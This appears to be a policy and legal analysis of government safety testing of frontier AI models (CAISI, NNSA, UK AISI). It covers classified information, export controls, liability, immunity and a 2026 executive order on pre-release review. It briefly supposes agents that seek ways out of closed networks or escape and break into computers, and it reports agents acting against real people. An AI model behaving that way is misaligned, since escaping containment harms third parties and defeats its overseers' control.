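CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and NIST says the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often CAISI holds its own copy of a model or which agencies may read the model's answers. In autumn 2026 the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

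The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic made a model available in a top-secret environment for this work. In August 2025 the company announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Neither organisation appears to have said whether the NNSA tested a version without refusals.

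UK AISI has received helpful-only models from OpenAI. It runs at least some agent tests in its own research environment while the developer hosts the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has about 100 staff, including some from British intelligence agencies. The institute publishes research and works with those agencies, so a developer should assume that officials elsewhere in the British government may learn what its model can do.

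| Exposure | Test by CAISI or the NNSA | Test by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Largely removed if every reader has the right clearance | Needs the US government's agreement |
| Deemed exports | None during the test if no foreign person takes part | Ordinary exports to Britain instead |
| Claims against the tester | Limited by federal immunity | Possible in Britain, difficult in the United States |
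| Claims against the developer | Remain | Remain, and may be an American victim's best option |

### Restricted Data

The NNSA's experts can compare a model's answer with classified information, and its staff are allowed to read the answer if it turns out to be Restricted Data. A private evaluator usually can't do either. If the model runs on an approved system and every reader has the right clearance and a need to know, nobody discloses the information to an unauthorised person. This removes the main risk under section 2277, the offence that can apply to federal contractors even if they mean no harm.

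A CAISI official cleared for other top-secret material would normally need separate permission to see Restricted Data, because the Energy Department has its own clearances for it. The model's location also matters, because if NNSA staff sent questions to a developer's ordinary servers, the servers might store the answers where engineers without clearances could read them.

The NNSA also can't simply send the transcripts back to the developer. In its work with Anthropic, it wrote a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. A developer can therefore improve its safeguards without reading the dangerous answers.

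However, testing a model for nuclear information can increase the developer's later exposure. Before the test, the developer could say it had no reason to think the model's answers were Restricted Data. It can no longer use that defence if the NNSA tells it that they are and it then lets a customer or private evaluator obtain the same answers. The developer is still better off knowing, because it can block the answers before release, but it has to act on what it learns.

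### Deemed exports

No deemed export occurs during a test in the United States if no foreign person takes part. Federal agencies can meet this condition more easily than most private evaluators because they hire mainly citizens for permanent posts. They still need to check whether contractors and visiting researchers are foreign persons.

A developer can still be exposed when a government tester shares its results. Suppose CAISI obtains a controlled pathogen protocol from a model and sends the transcript to the developer, where a South African engineer opens it to repair the filter. The developer has probably made a deemed export, even though CAISI handled the protocol correctly. CAISI could avoid this by sending only scores and a general description, or by naming which of the developer's staff may see the transcript.

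### Claims against the government

The United States has sovereign immunity, so people can sue it only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for negligence by federal employees acting within their jobs, if a private person would be liable under the law of the state where the negligence occurred. The widow in the anthrax case sued under this act. Under a 1988 amendment, claimants must generally sue the United States rather than the individual employee, so a CAISI tester has more personal protection from civil suits than a private biologist.

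The most important of the act's several exceptions protects discretionary decisions based on public policy. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court applied this exception to the Texas City disaster of 1947, in which ammonium nitrate fertiliser made under a government programme exploded and killed more than 500 people. The court held that the government was immune for its decisions about how to make and ship the fertiliser. Congress later passed a special law to compensate the victims.

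A decision to test a model without safeguards looks like a protected policy decision, because officials have to weigh the danger of testing against the danger of not knowing. The discretionary function exception does not apply when an employee breaks a specific mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a child caught polio from a vaccine, and the Supreme Court let his family's claim proceed because it alleged that officials had ignored required safety checks. If a binding rule required CAISI to disconnect a test network from the internet and an employee failed to do so, the government could lose its immunity.

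Victims can use that argument only if they can find a mandatory rule, and rules for testing frontier models may be classified or unpublished. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, so a breach would not by itself defeat federal immunity, although a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful private company would do.

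The act also excludes claims based on strict liability and claims for injuries suffered abroad. If a protocol leaked from a CAISI server and someone used it in London, victims there could not recover from the US government under the act.

### Claims against contractors

Developers and private evaluators do not share the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes contractors from its definition of a federal employee, so a company has to rely on a separate defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. His father sued the manufacturer over the hatch's design. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

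- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A developer would struggle to meet the first condition because it designed its model for the commercial market and CAISI did not specify how the model should work. The condition would be easier to meet if the claim concerned only the missing safeguards and CAISI had requested a version without them in writing. Even then, the developer would have to show that CAISI made a considered choice about the design and did not just accept what the developer offered.

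The duty to warn is especially important for agents. If a developer knows from its own tests that a model looks for ways out of closed networks, it should tell CAISI before the agency connects the model to anything. A developer that concealed this behaviour would lose the defence.

Courts also disagree about how broadly *Boyle* applies. The Ninth Circuit has limited the defence to military equipment, while the Third Circuit has applied it to a civilian ambulance. A developer that lends CAISI a model under a voluntary agreement may not be selling the government anything, so a court could find that the defence does not apply.

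A private evaluator that runs a test for an agency might instead rely on an older rule, which protects contractors that do what the government validly authorised and directed. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court refused this protection to a marketing company that had allegedly ignored the Navy's instructions by sending recruitment texts to people who had not agreed to receive them. An evaluator that misconfigured a network, contrary to the agency's instructions, would probably lose the protection for the same reason.

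### What is left for the developer

A test by CAISI weakens one of the strongest claims against a developer, that it chose an unfit evaluator, because it would be hard to call the developer careless for trusting a federal agency with its model. But the developer remains responsible for its own servers and staff, and for any known danger it failed to disclose.

Federal immunity can also increase what the developer must pay. Suppose a protocol leaks from a CAISI system and the victims of the resulting attack lose $500 million. A court finds CAISI 90% responsible and the developer 10% responsible for ignoring a warning. If the government is immune, the victims cannot collect from it. Where state law makes each careless party liable only for its own share, the developer owes $50 million. In a state that lets victims collect the whole loss from any careless party, the developer could owe $500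 million and generally could not recover the other $450 million from the government.

Immunity protects only the government, so a developer that moves a test into government should ask for a federal contract with an indemnity under Public Law 85-804.

### Sending a model to UK AISI

Because UK AISI is a foreign organisation, a developer may still need a licence to send it controlled answers, especially about military biological agents. License Exception GOV or Britain's membership of the Australia Group may cover some other controlled answers. CAISI can't grant an export licence, even though it is in the same department as BIS.

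A model's answers about nuclear weapons require a different channel, a 1958 agreement under which the American and British governments can exchange some information about these weapons. A private developer can't use that agreement on its own, so the US government would have to approve the transfer or make it.

Political permission to share a model is separate from an export licence. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed this policy. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the earlier policy as a request to developers. Withdrawing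 that request did not grant an export licence, so any model answer that needed one in September still needed one in November.

The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified, because the access depends on voluntary agreements with developers and on an American policy that changed within weeks.

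An American injured by a British test would also have difficulty suing the British government in US courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act lets them hear some claims over injuries in the United States, but several courts have required the whole wrong to take place there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court rejected his claim because Ethiopia's part in the alleged spying took place abroad. A company attacked by an agent that UK AISI ran from London could meet the same obstacle. It could sue in Britain, where the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows negligence claims against the government, but suing the American developer might be easier. Such a case is plausible, since UK AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

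### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs them to create a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

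The order provides for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and for limits on how the government uses a model. It contains no liability shield, indemnity or export authorization, and it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the order left the details of protecting weights and trade secrets to later work. A company could negotiate a separate contract with enforceable terms. Without one, it would have little recourse after a leak, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authority but doesn't let the company sue.

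The order may even worry some evaluators, because it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers, and it makes no exception for testing. If an honest evaluator's agent escapes and breaks into a computer, the evaluator can still argue that the break-in was unintentional.

The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covers only closed models and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. Such models would normally have safeguards, so CAISI's separate agreements probably remain the more important source of models without them.

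Companies' lawyers have had trouble studying the terms. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials showed companies the final text at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it. Sources said that basic questions remained open, including who would review the models and how to define the ones covered. The text also had no process for reporting incidents publicly. On 9 October a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but Reuters' account mentions no legal basis for the requirement and no protection for companies that report.

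It is also unclear whether the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. The published order does not forbid it. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order puts the American review first, and the British test might begin up to 30 days later. If UK AISI doesn't count as one, the public text does not specify when it may have the model. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The October reversal suggests that the administration now accepts British testing before release, but the framework's text apparently remains unpublished.

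### Capacity and secrecy

CAISI has little money for the work developers might want to hand over to it. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press investigation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the whole budget would pay for 17 to 33 audits a year. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

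Some results need to stay secret, since a public report on how well a model designs a nuclear weapon could help someone build one. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research altogether, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress began asking why in August. If CAISI replaced private evaluators, outsiders might learn only that a test had taken place.

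Secrecy could also hurt developers. A company accused of releasing a dangerous model might want to prove that federal experts had tested it and found the safeguards adequate. If the results are classified, the government can refuse to disclose them, and the company would have to defend itself without its best evidence.

### Political pressure and the fear of restrictions

The White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not help an outsider judge whether a favourable result was honest.

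Government pressure could also hurt a company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, arguing that review is now voluntary in name only. As evidence, it cites the June export controls on Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

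CAISI belongs to the department that can restrict exports, so after the June letters developers also have reason to be wary of giving it a model without refusals. They could ask for a written promise that officials will not use test results to impose controls. The government should probably refuse to make that promise absolute, since testing may reveal a real emergency. It could more reasonably agree to tell the developer what it found and allow time for a repair before restricting the model, unless the danger was immediate.

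Developers might also use a government test as a reason to refuse private ones, which would remove a check on the government's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, already criticises the executive order for letting the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. In FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch errors.

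### A private evaluator in a government facility

An agency could let a private evaluator work on government premises. The agency would control the network and store the hazardous output, while the evaluator would write the questions, grade the answers and draw its own conclusions. This would suit small evaluators, which may know more about a subject than the agency does but can't afford a classified facility.

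Liu proposes a version of this for federally funded research centres, private organisations such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that do long-term work for the government. Many already have secure facilities, and their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Liu would have them assess the government's evaluation standards and leave the final decisions to federal agencies. They could also host specialists from organisations such as SecureBio, although that goes beyond her proposal.

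Private companies already cooperate with CAISI on less sensitive work. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI companies, worked with it on a chemistry test of 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has tried the test on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The partnership shows that CAISI can draw on outside expertise, but it is a poor model of independence because Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

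The legal benefits would depend on how the agency set up the project. A federal contract could allow an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 and give the evaluator some protection when it follows instructions. Access controls could prevent deemed exports, and cleared staff could handle Restricted Data. But the evaluator's employees would not become federal employees just by working in a federal building, so victims could still sue their organisation. The employees would also have to comply with section 2277 because they work for a federal contractor.

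Foreign citizens can rarely get American security clearances, so this arrangement would exclude some of the best biologists from classified tests. An agency could run most biological tests in an unclassified but closed facility and apply for export licences to cover the foreign specialists it expects to need. It could reserve the classified rooms for nuclear questions and for the few biological answers that require them.

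Publication would be the hardest term to negotiate. People with access to classified information usually agree to let the government review what they write about it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without review. An evaluator that accepts such terms loses some of the freedom that makes a private test valuable. Before the test, the evaluator could ask the agency to agree to let it publish its scores, an outline of its methods and any disagreement with the official conclusion. The agreement could set a fixed deadline for removing classified details, so that neither the agency nor the developer could suppress an unwelcome result by not replying.
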